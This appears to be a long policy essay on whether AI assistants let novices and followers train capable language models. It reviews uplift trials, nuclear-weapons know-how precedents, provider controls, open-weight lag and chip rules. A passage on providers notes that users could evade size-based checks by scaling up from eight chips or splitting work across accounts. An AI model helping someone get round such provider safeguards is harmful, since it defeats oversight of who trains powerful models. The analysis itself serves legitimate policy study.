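Such tests are hard to keep current. By the time researchers have run and written up the experiment, new models may have learned the answer from the published paper, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. Testing each generation of models requires new unpublished research and authors willing to spend days reviewing a machine's attempt. Benchmarks with automatic scores are much easier to repeat, so the evidence about work that agents do well will always be more recent.

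Newer models have improved quickly at the speedrun and at post-training, and they have probably improved at least a little at open-ended research. But METR's November results still showed the gap in judgement, and the newer models Baig and colleagues tested did not reliably beat older ones. Progress on scored tasks is a poor basis for predicting when agents will be able to rediscover a company's secrets.

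### What a follower needs

A company that wants to lead has to find methods nobody else has, but someone content to be some months behind can often wait for other people to publish them. University researchers published SDPO with code, and anyone could use it from January 2026. An agent that scored 100% on InnovationEval would therefore have given its owner a method that was already free to download. The pretraining tests support the same conclusion, since an agent that reuses a public recipe still ends up with a trained model.

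Secrets spread in other ways too. Researchers change employers, as Mirendil's founders did, and separate groups often arrive at the same idea. Distillation from a stronger model passes on some of the benefit of a private method without revealing the method, although companies can restrict access to their models or forbid distillation.

A follower that waits for methods to be published has to make up for the missing ones with extra computing, and it will wait longer if the leaders stop publishing. The leaders are also using agents to speed up their own research, so a six-month lag could come to mean a larger difference in ability than it does now. A government that wants the most capable model in the world would find this unacceptable, but it may hardly matter to a group that wants a model as good as last year's best.

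Followers still have to choose among thousands of published methods, many of which don't work outside the paper that introduced them. This takes the kind of judgement that TASTE found models lack. But the developers of successful open models have already done much of the choosing. Their technical reports list the methods they kept after trying many others, and Marin and Hugging Face also describe the ones they dropped. An agent can benefit from the developers' judgement by copying such a list, even if it couldn't have made the choices itself.

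## Controlled trials: what assistants do for novices and for experts

No beginner took part in any of these tests. They measured what agents could do alone, or what experts could do with them. Uplift is a different quantity. Each person has two possible results on a task, Y(1) with the assistant and Y(0) without it, and the average uplift is

uplift = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

A benchmark of an agent working alone doesn't measure how well a beginner would do with the agent or without it. If the agent scores 60 alone, a beginner directing it might score 70 by noticing a mistake, or 40 by interrupting good work. Without the agent, the same beginner might score 10, or 50 with a good tutorial.

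Nobody can observe how one person would do on one task both with and without an assistant. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers therefore assign people to two groups at random and give only one group the assistant. If the groups are large enough, they are alike on average in everything else, so any difference in results too big to be chance is due to the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that the word "uplift" presupposes a positive effect, and in one well-known trial the effect was not positive.

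No published trial seems to have tested whether an assistant helps people with little background in machine learning train or fine-tune a language model. The closest trials come from data science, biology, computer security, robotics and ordinary programming.

### Consultants doing data science

The closest trial is *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. In spring 2024 they recruited consultants at BCG, a management consulting firm, and gave half of them GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it. The other half had a lesson in using Google and programmers' websites. More than 60% of the participants had never coded or knew only the basics. Each person attempted two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning and combining data in Python, finding faults in statistical and machine learning analyses, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4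 would get wrong by itself.

For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how many points below the data scientists' average the consultants scored.

| Task | Shortfall without GPT-4 | Shortfall with GPT-4 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 63% |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 40% |

On the coding and statistics tasks, the consultants with the least coding experience gained the most from GPT-4. It substituted for skills they lacked, at least for an afternoon. But it closed the smallest share of the gap between consultants and data scientists on the prediction task, which most resembles training a model. In that task, the consultants had to choose their own method and decide how to measure predictability. Even the consultants who could already code scored 20 points below the data scientists on it,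 though they nearly matched the data scientists on the other two tasks.

The trial did not cover deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, and nobody had to do a project from start to finish. Only 487 of the 986 recruits completed both tasks, although the dropout rate was similar in the two groups.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A much longer trial had a much less encouraging result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

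Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

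An obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any AI model. Training a language model doesn't take physical skill, so the trial might seem to have little bearing on it.

The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well, though. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which is delicate manual work. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they typically did so about six days sooner. AI did not raise the success rate in molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the right DNA pieces and chemicals. This is desk work, and the models often got it wrong. People with AI requested their materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. A wrong setting that looks right could mislead a beginner training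 a model in the same way.

When the whole task is on a computer, novices can gain much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But this study differed from the laboratory one in more than the absence of manual work. Most of its tests had fixed questions with known answers, while the laboratory novices had to manage a project for eight weeks.

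The models alone often did better than the novices using them. People ignored good answers or did not know what to ask. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. In that trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would not have been enough.

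### From chatbots to agents

Computer security shows more clearly how much depends on the type of assistant. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people on hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI models, which they used as chatbots. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder exercises, with or without AI, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models also refused some requests from half the people who had them.

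This work needed no manual skill either, so doing everything on a computer was not enough to produce a large benefit. A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Claude Code, which could run commands and read the results itself. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

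Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) found the same effect in robotics. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave them a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. The team without Claude ruled out the easiest way to connect to the robot because of wrong advice online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

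With only two teams, one bad decision like this can account for much of the difference. The participants were also technical staff at an AI company who used Claude every day, so they were closer to Mirendil's researcher than to someone who has never written a program.

Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did those four tasks without a human partner in under ten minutes. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a common progression in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. But neither Opus 4.7 nor the original volunteers could program the dog to bring the ball back on its own, though the volunteers could get the ball back by steering the dog by hand. A colleague with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked.

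Small training jobs like those in PostTrainBench have already reached the last of these stages, so the uplift for a beginner on such jobs is almost certainly large. The uplift is much harder to predict for longer projects, where the agent sometimes makes mistakes that the beginner has to notice.

### Experts and experienced developers

The best-known trial with experts is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers complete a set of tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI tools for. Fortune reported that the 16 developers had expected the tools to speed them up. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%).

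METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first one. METR (2026) found that with AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore missing, so the true time saving was probably larger.

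More recent figures for experts are estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers judged that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's staff merged each day and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

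Whether beginners gain more than experts seems to depend on the work. In earlier trials in call centres, consulting, legal work and writing, less skilled people usually gained most. But when researchers gave small business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones got worse. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced got the productivity gains. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reports that data science students with stronger backgrounds did better with AI than their classmates, while novices mostly used it to get past immediate problems such as errors.

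The Utrecht study was not a trial, and its data end in 2024, but the pattern makes sense. An assistant can bring a beginner close to an expert's level when a good answer is easy to recognise and use. An expert has the advantage when the user has to decide whether the advice suits their situation, as the Kenyan owners did. Training a model involves both kinds of work.

### Finishing a task without understanding it

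An assistant may let people finish work that they could not explain or check. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

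The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

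How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four people who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as well as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been better programmers already.

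BCG's consultants did not retain much either. Those who had used GPT-4 did far better work on the tasks, but they were no better than the others at answering technical questions without it. They had also become more confident that GPT-4 could solve problems that were beyond it. Both trials lasted a few hours at most, though. People who worked with an assistant for months might learn a good deal, as Constantin seems to have done while building his Victorian chatbot.

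Someone who always has an assistant may not need to learn what it can supply, but they do need a way to tell when it is wrong. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, notes that workers may lack the knowledge to check what they produce with AI. This is a particular problem in model training, where many faults cause no error message. A beginner who sees the loss falling has little reason to suspect that half the model started from the wrong random numbers. Good tests can replace some of this knowledge, since anyone can compare two scores. But Hugging Face's engineers noticed the fault in their model only because they knew what score to expect after a trillion tokens.

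### A trial of model training

A direct trial could give each participant 400 H100-hours, about the same as a PreTrainBench run, and 80 hours of working time over four weeks. The goal would be to build a small chat model from scratch, including pretraining and post-training. Everyone could read published recipes and use free software. To separate skill replacement from labour saving, the trial would need both novices and experienced engineers:

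| Who does the work | Help available | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Internet only | 60 |
| Novices | Internet and a chatbot | 60 |
| Novices | Internet and an agent that runs commands | 60 |
| Experienced engineers | Internet only | 30 |
| Experienced engineers | Internet and the same agent | 30 |
| No one | The same agent, with a standard instruction | 30 runs |

The novices would be people who can program a little but have never trained a model. The uplift is the difference in results between novices with agents and novices with only the internet. Comparing novices who have agents with agents working alone would show whether a beginner improves or worsens the result. The most informative comparison would be between novices and engineers who have the same agent. If their models were equally good, the agent would have replaced the skill this project requires, but if the engineers' models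 were much better, expertise would still matter.

The number of people needed depends on how often they succeed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs 59 novices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% without AI to 30% with it, and 431 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only about 6% succeeded in each group. A score on hidden tests would be a safer main outcome, because it still provides information when nobody reaches a fixed standard. Judges could also chat with the models that participants trained, without knowing who made them, which might reveal faults that the tests miss.

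Other measures would show whether people could check their own work. The organisers could plant a bug that raises no error in the software they supply and count how many participants find it. Participants could predict their model's score before seeing the results, and afterwards try to diagnose several failed training runs from the logs without AI.

Each person should work under only one condition. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025), people trained models to classify images and judge the sentiment of text, using both a language-model interface and ordinary programming, in random order. That design suits short exercises, but after four weeks of training a model, participants would no longer be novices when they switched to the second condition.

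Keeping the comparison group from using AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first online pilot, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite a clear warning. Hong and colleagues mostly prevented this by supplying the computers and blocking AI services. Participants would also need good pay, since METR had trouble at $50 an hour.

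At $3.80 per chip-hour, chips for all 270 runs would cost about $410,000. Paying novices $30 an hour and engineers $150 would add about $1.15 million. The total of roughly $1.6 million, before staff and agents' fees, is similar to the $1.9 million the laboratory trial cost. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since his trial took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during it. He suggests that a trial could keep recruiting and test new participants as new models appear.

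Even this trial would cover only small models, because giving each of 180 novices $10 million for a large run would cost too much. Researchers could partly fill the gap with logs from a large run. They could show participants the record of Marin 32B up to its first loss spikes, let them consult an agent, and ask what they would do next. Unpublished logs from another large run would work better, because newer agents may have been trained on accounts of how the Marin run turned out.

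## Know-how as a control point, from nuclear weapons to model training

Nobody has run such a trial, but governments that want to limit who can build capable models already have to decide how far they can rely on the scarcity of skill. If they can rely on it, know-how is a control point, meaning something that people need to build a technology and that others can withhold or regulate. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, computing power, money and a test site, and asks how much tacit knowledge matters as well.

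### How long it took to copy a bomb

In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi argue that know-how matters a good deal in building nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapons designers and compared the histories of national bomb programmes.

The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, needed far more people than its founders expected. The first plans, in 1942, were for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Physicists had the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and much of the remaining work was engineering that they had thought would be simple.

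Countries that began with some of the Americans' results did not go any faster:

| Programme | Head start | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1942 | None | 3 years |
| Soviet Union, from 1945 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy | 4 years |
| Britain, from 1947 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 years |
| China, from about 1955 | Soviet training and a reactor, but no detailed bomb design | About 9 years |
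| Iraq, from the mid-1970s | Published research, software and equipment from abroad | No test by 1991 |

The Soviet and British teams tried to copy the American design but ended up repeating much of the original work. Officials wondered why the leader of the Soviet project wanted as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and still took several years to master part of it.

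These times are only a rough guide to how much skill mattered, because each country also had to produce its own fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium), and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also acknowledge that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which is some evidence against a theory that stresses hands-on experience.

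Computers did not remove the need for experienced designers. By the late 1980s, a program for simulating a nuclear explosion could have a million lines of code, but designers still relied on their own judgement about which results to trust. One of them tried to write a classified textbook but could not put the knowledge into writing. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the United States had only about fifty good designers. According to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency said in 2005 that the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus.

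MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, conclude that the tacit knowledge behind nuclear weapons can die with the people who hold it, so the world could partly "uninvent" the weapons. Anyone who wanted them back would have to go through something like the original process of invention. They expect this to cause delay, and compare tacit knowledge to friction. In a world with good inspections, the delay might be long enough for others to notice a revived programme. But their research doesn't rule out a crude device made by people who take short cuts. Some of the designers they interviewed also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of experience.

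### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment in the 1960s seems to suggest the opposite. In May 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified publications. They worked on it half-time. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. The team submitted their final design in September 1966 and a complete draft of their report that December, after three person-years of work.

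David Dobson, one of the designers, remembered hearing from the laboratory afterwards that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima (National Security Archive, 2025).

The conditions were generous, though. The designers were to assume they could have any material in any shape, according to the rules reproduced in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). This spared them much of the work that had overwhelmed Los Alamos. Livermore's senior staff also stood in for the support groups a real country would need, answering the designers' written requests for calculations and test results. Two Livermore physicists who checked the design with better software thought the designers were too confident about its power. The designers were among the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any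 three physicists could have done the same.

The experiment and the history are fairly consistent. A few very good physicists could design a basic bomb from published knowledge, but building one took fissile material and a large organisation with many practical skills. According to the report on the experiment, plutonium facilities would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, in the money of the time. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

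### Where model training differs

An agent that writes a working training program has both designed and built it, because software needs no separate manufacturing step. The Nth Country Experiment's rule about materials, which was unrealistic for nuclear weapons, is therefore close to realistic for anyone who has chips. The difficult manufacturing in AI happens in the factories that make the chips, and the chips are the nearest equivalent of fissile material.

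Finished models are also far easier to copy than bombs. Britain could not exactly reproduce a bomb that its own scientists had helped to design, but anyone with enough storage can download a perfect copy of Kimi K3. A group that only wants to use a capable model does not need to learn to train one. Training skill matters to groups that want a model better than those they can download, or different in ways that modest fine-tuning cannot achieve.

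Practice is also easier to get in model training than it was in weapons design. Weapons designers had few tests to learn from, and each explosion destroyed the nearest instruments. A team training a model gets a continuous record of the run and can try many ideas cheaply on small models. The largest runs are the exception, because nobody can afford to practise at that scale very often. Marin's worst loss spikes, for example, began after more than two trillion tokens.

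Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the best comparison for AI assistants. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, measuring instruments and software, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call black boxes because they do work that earlier teams had to do themselves. The programme's main weakness was a lack of skilled people. A coding agent is also a black box, but it can operate other tools and correct some of its own mistakes, so it supplies some of the skill that Iraq could not buy.

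The need for large teams also made secret programmes easier to detect. US intelligence followed South Africa's relatively small covert programme in reasonable detail. If agents let four people do the work of forty, outsiders will have fewer recruits and departures to notice, although the chip cluster will be just as big.

### The case for relying on know-how

The argument for treating know-how as a control point is that few people can train a capable model, and their skill stays with them and their employers. Nobody else can buy that skill, in a product or otherwise, or rebuild it quickly. A government that influences those people and companies would therefore influence who builds capable models.

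The claim that know-how is scarce is the easiest of these to defend, at least for large models. Mirendil hired its staff from four leading AI companies, which suggests that experience with large training runs is hard to find elsewhere. But Marin, Arcee AI and Magic have trained large models too, and the people who could lead such a run probably well outnumber the fifty good bomb designers of the late 1980s.

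It is harder to believe that the skill stays with its holders. Bomb designers worked under strict secrecy, yet a description of their first design reached the Soviet Union before the first test. AI researchers change employers, found companies and publish papers. Much of their skill is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which they can share in a blog post.

Magic's history suggests that a newcomer can rebuild the skill in less than two years. Its first attempts at larger pretraining runs, in late 2024, "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". By September 2026, Magic estimated that its recipe was about 500 times as efficient as its late-2024 recipe, and most of that improvement came after early 2026. The company describes itself as probably the smallest team training models with trillions of parameters. Magic does not say how much AI assistants helped.

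Magic has also described how it tests proposed changes. It trains three models for each one, the largest with about a hundred times the compute of the smallest, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will still help at full scale. Judging small experiments was one of the skills that published recipes left out, and other teams can now copy Magic's procedure. They would still need the chips, and most newcomers would take longer than Magic's specialist staff.

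Assistants cast doubt on the last claim, that no product supplies the skill. It is already false for small models and narrow tasks, since an agent can do the post-training for less than $50. For a large model, it may still be true at the points where a run needs an experienced person, but nobody has measured how often a beginner's run reaches such a point. Scarce know-how therefore looks much more like friction than a barrier. Newcomers lose time and waste chips, and assistants are reducing both losses.

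### Rules that permit only narrow tools

If a treaty banned training general-purpose models above some level of capability but permitted specialised tools, a permitted coding assistant could still help people train the banned models. The assistant would seem to qualify as specialised because it does one kind of work that ordinary businesses want. But a large part of training a model is writing and fixing code, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call software engineering a key component of AI research and development.

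The treaty could instead define permitted tools by what they can do, and ban any assistant that is good at training models. This would probably take the best assistants away from all programmers, because programming and training models take so many of the same skills. For example, an agent that can speed up a bank's database can usually find out why a training program is slow.

Developers could also try to remove only an assistant's knowledge of model training, but users could restore much of it by giving the assistant documents to read. Lim and colleagues' agent did better when it had a skill library to read. The remaining option is to set rules for how people use assistants, which someone would have to enforce by monitoring that use.

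### What assistant providers can withhold

Companies that sell assistants over the internet are in the best position to monitor how they are used. They can check who their customers are, refuse to serve some countries, and train their models to turn down certain requests. A few companies handle all the requests to their own models, which gives governments a more convenient control point than scarce human experts ever could.

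Identity checks work best against groups a provider already knows to refuse. They do little to stop a front company, a reseller or an employee of a respectable customer. Regional limits have the same weakness, because a company can open an office or rent servers in another country.

Refusals are the hardest to get right, because legitimate and worrying training work look alike. A hospital, a university and a group planning a harmful model would all ask an agent to remove duplicate documents, speed up the training code and explain a jump in the loss. These requests would not reveal what the model was for. An agent that refused all of them would also obstruct safety research. For example, the agents that trained flattery and deception out of small models used ordinary training methods.

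A provider can learn more from the size of a job than from its content. Few customers need a settings file for 2,000 chips, so a provider could ask those few for proof of who they are and what they are building. But users could avoid this check by getting the code working on eight chips and changing the number later, or by dividing the work among several accounts. Providers could also weaken the assistance they give, but Fable 5 came first in the NanoGPT speedrun even though Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

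Providers have also tried to stop rivals from distilling their models. American companies strengthened their defences during 2026, and for about two months after Kimi K3, Chinese developers released no new flagship. Some commentators concluded that Chinese models had depended on distillation. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls the release the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot had earlier credited K3's gains to its own work on architecture. However, one release can't show how much distillation helped. Without the new defences, Moonshot might have released a better model, or released it sooner.

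### Three months behind

Limits on closed assistants can be effective only to the extent that those assistants are better than the best ones anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

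Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap used to be much larger. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024.

The evidence so far suggests that open-weight models are no further behind at training other models than they are on these indexes, which measure general ability. Kimi K3 came a close second on PostTrainBench and almost matched Claude Opus 5 in the speedrun.

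Running a model such as Kimi K3 privately takes a lot of hardware. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 H100s. But anyone who plans to train a large model will already have that many chips. Other users can pay for access. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

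If every closed provider now refused to help with model training, a determined group would have to use open-weight assistants about as good as the closed ones of three or four months earlier. That is a small setback for a year-long project, but it would grow if developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag behind the leaders is longer.

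### Whether leaders gain more than followers

Leading companies use assistants too, and they have advantages that followers lack. They use their own newest models before anyone else does, they own more chips for experiments, and their private logs record faults that nobody else has seen. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to a company figure cited by Chan and colleagues, and the share at Anthropic is higher. If assistants help leaders more than followers, know-how could become a bigger advantage even as it becomes easier for beginners to start.

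OpenAI published the pretraining record of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Between 2022 and early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

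The acceleration came as AI was writing a growing share of the code at leading companies, but we can't conclude from the timing alone that assistants caused it. Larger clusters or a few human discoveries might explain much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Efficient methods are a form of know-how, so on this view OpenAI's advantage in skill may be growing.

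Open-weight models have kept up better than that would suggest. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If OpenAI's pretraining sped up so much and the lag did not grow, the followers must have sped up as well, or made up the difference in post-training. The gap in ability can still widen when the lag stays constant. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index. If the leaders improved twice as fast and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points.

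Followers also have more of the kind of work that agents do well. If agents can do a share f of a project and do it k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people. A leader spends half its time looking for new methods, which agents are still weak at, so it can hand over only the other half and speeds up 1.8 times. A follower can hand over 80% of its work because other people have already found the methods, so it speeds up 3.6 times. These shares are invented, and the example leaves out waiting for chips, which slows everyone down. It shows how a follower could gain more than a leader from the same assistant, though in practice the leader has a better one.

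Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Publication also shows them that much faster progress is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that knowing what is possible mattered in the nuclear case. Britain's first test helped persuade France that a bomb was within reach, and China's had a similar effect on developing countries.

### Keeping a lead and holding others back

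How much the lag matters depends on what a government wants. Some governments want their own country's companies to stay ahead. For that purpose, slowing rivals by even a few months is useful, and if the leader speeds up more than its followers do, it can let them improve without losing its lead.

Others want to prevent anyone outside a small group from building a model above some fixed level of capability, for example one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A lead doesn't help with this, because if the leaders reach that level in January and open-weight models are four months behind, anyone can download a dangerous model in May. The restriction would have to stop every capable group indefinitely.

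It would also have to keep up with falling costs. Magic estimates that its largest run, which cost about $4 million, produced a base model that would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe. When a given level of capability becomes 25 times cheaper to reach, many more groups can afford it, and they can afford more mistakes along the way.

Pachocki proposes that each leading company agree not to train a model below a certain loss until the company can understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's own record and some drawbacks of the idea. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later.

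Models can improve a good deal without any change in that loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. The newer models were nevertheless more capable, and their scores rose about half as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Agents have also practised post-training more than any other part of model training, so a group that could not pretrain a better model could still use assistants to improve an existing one.

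The short lag is another problem for companies that hold back. If a leader stopped releasing better models for more than about three months, and its followers kept up their present pace, an open-weight model would catch up with the best model it sold.

### Cheaper experts and the same chips

If assistants replace nine tenths of the expert labour in a project and the price of compute stays the same, the total cost falls from L + C to 0.1L + C, where L is the original cost of labour and C is the cost of compute. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical year-long projects in which each expert costs $500,000 a year.

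| | Small model | Large model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts before | 4 | 40 | 200 |
| Labour before | $2 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Compute | $0.5 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Total before | $2.5 million | $30 million | $1.1 billion |
| Total after | $0.7 million | $12 million | $1.01 billion |
| Saving | 72% | 60% | 8% |
| Compute's share of the total, before and after | 20%, then 71% | 33%, then 83% | 91%, then 99% |

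The large model in the table has about the same compute budget as Mirendil-Base. The $18 million saving is substantial, but the fall from 40 experts to four probably matters more, because a company or government with money can find four good people much more easily than 40. At the frontier, the project still costs almost as much as before, so anyone who could not afford it still can't.

Real savings would be smaller, because agents cost money to use and less experienced teams waste chip time. If poor decisions doubled the compute for the large model, the project would cost $22 million, still $8 million less than before. The saving would disappear if that compute rose to 2.8 times its original cost.

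In all three projects, compute makes up a larger share of the final budget. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track a similar figure, the capital share of their spending on AI research, as a sign of how far automation has gone. They also warn that automation could put control over AI in fewer hands, because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might object to its decisions. As expert labour gets cheaper, chips become the main thing left to control for anyone who wants to restrict AI development from outside.

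### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, the US government has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

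Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it can tell who is renting the chips.

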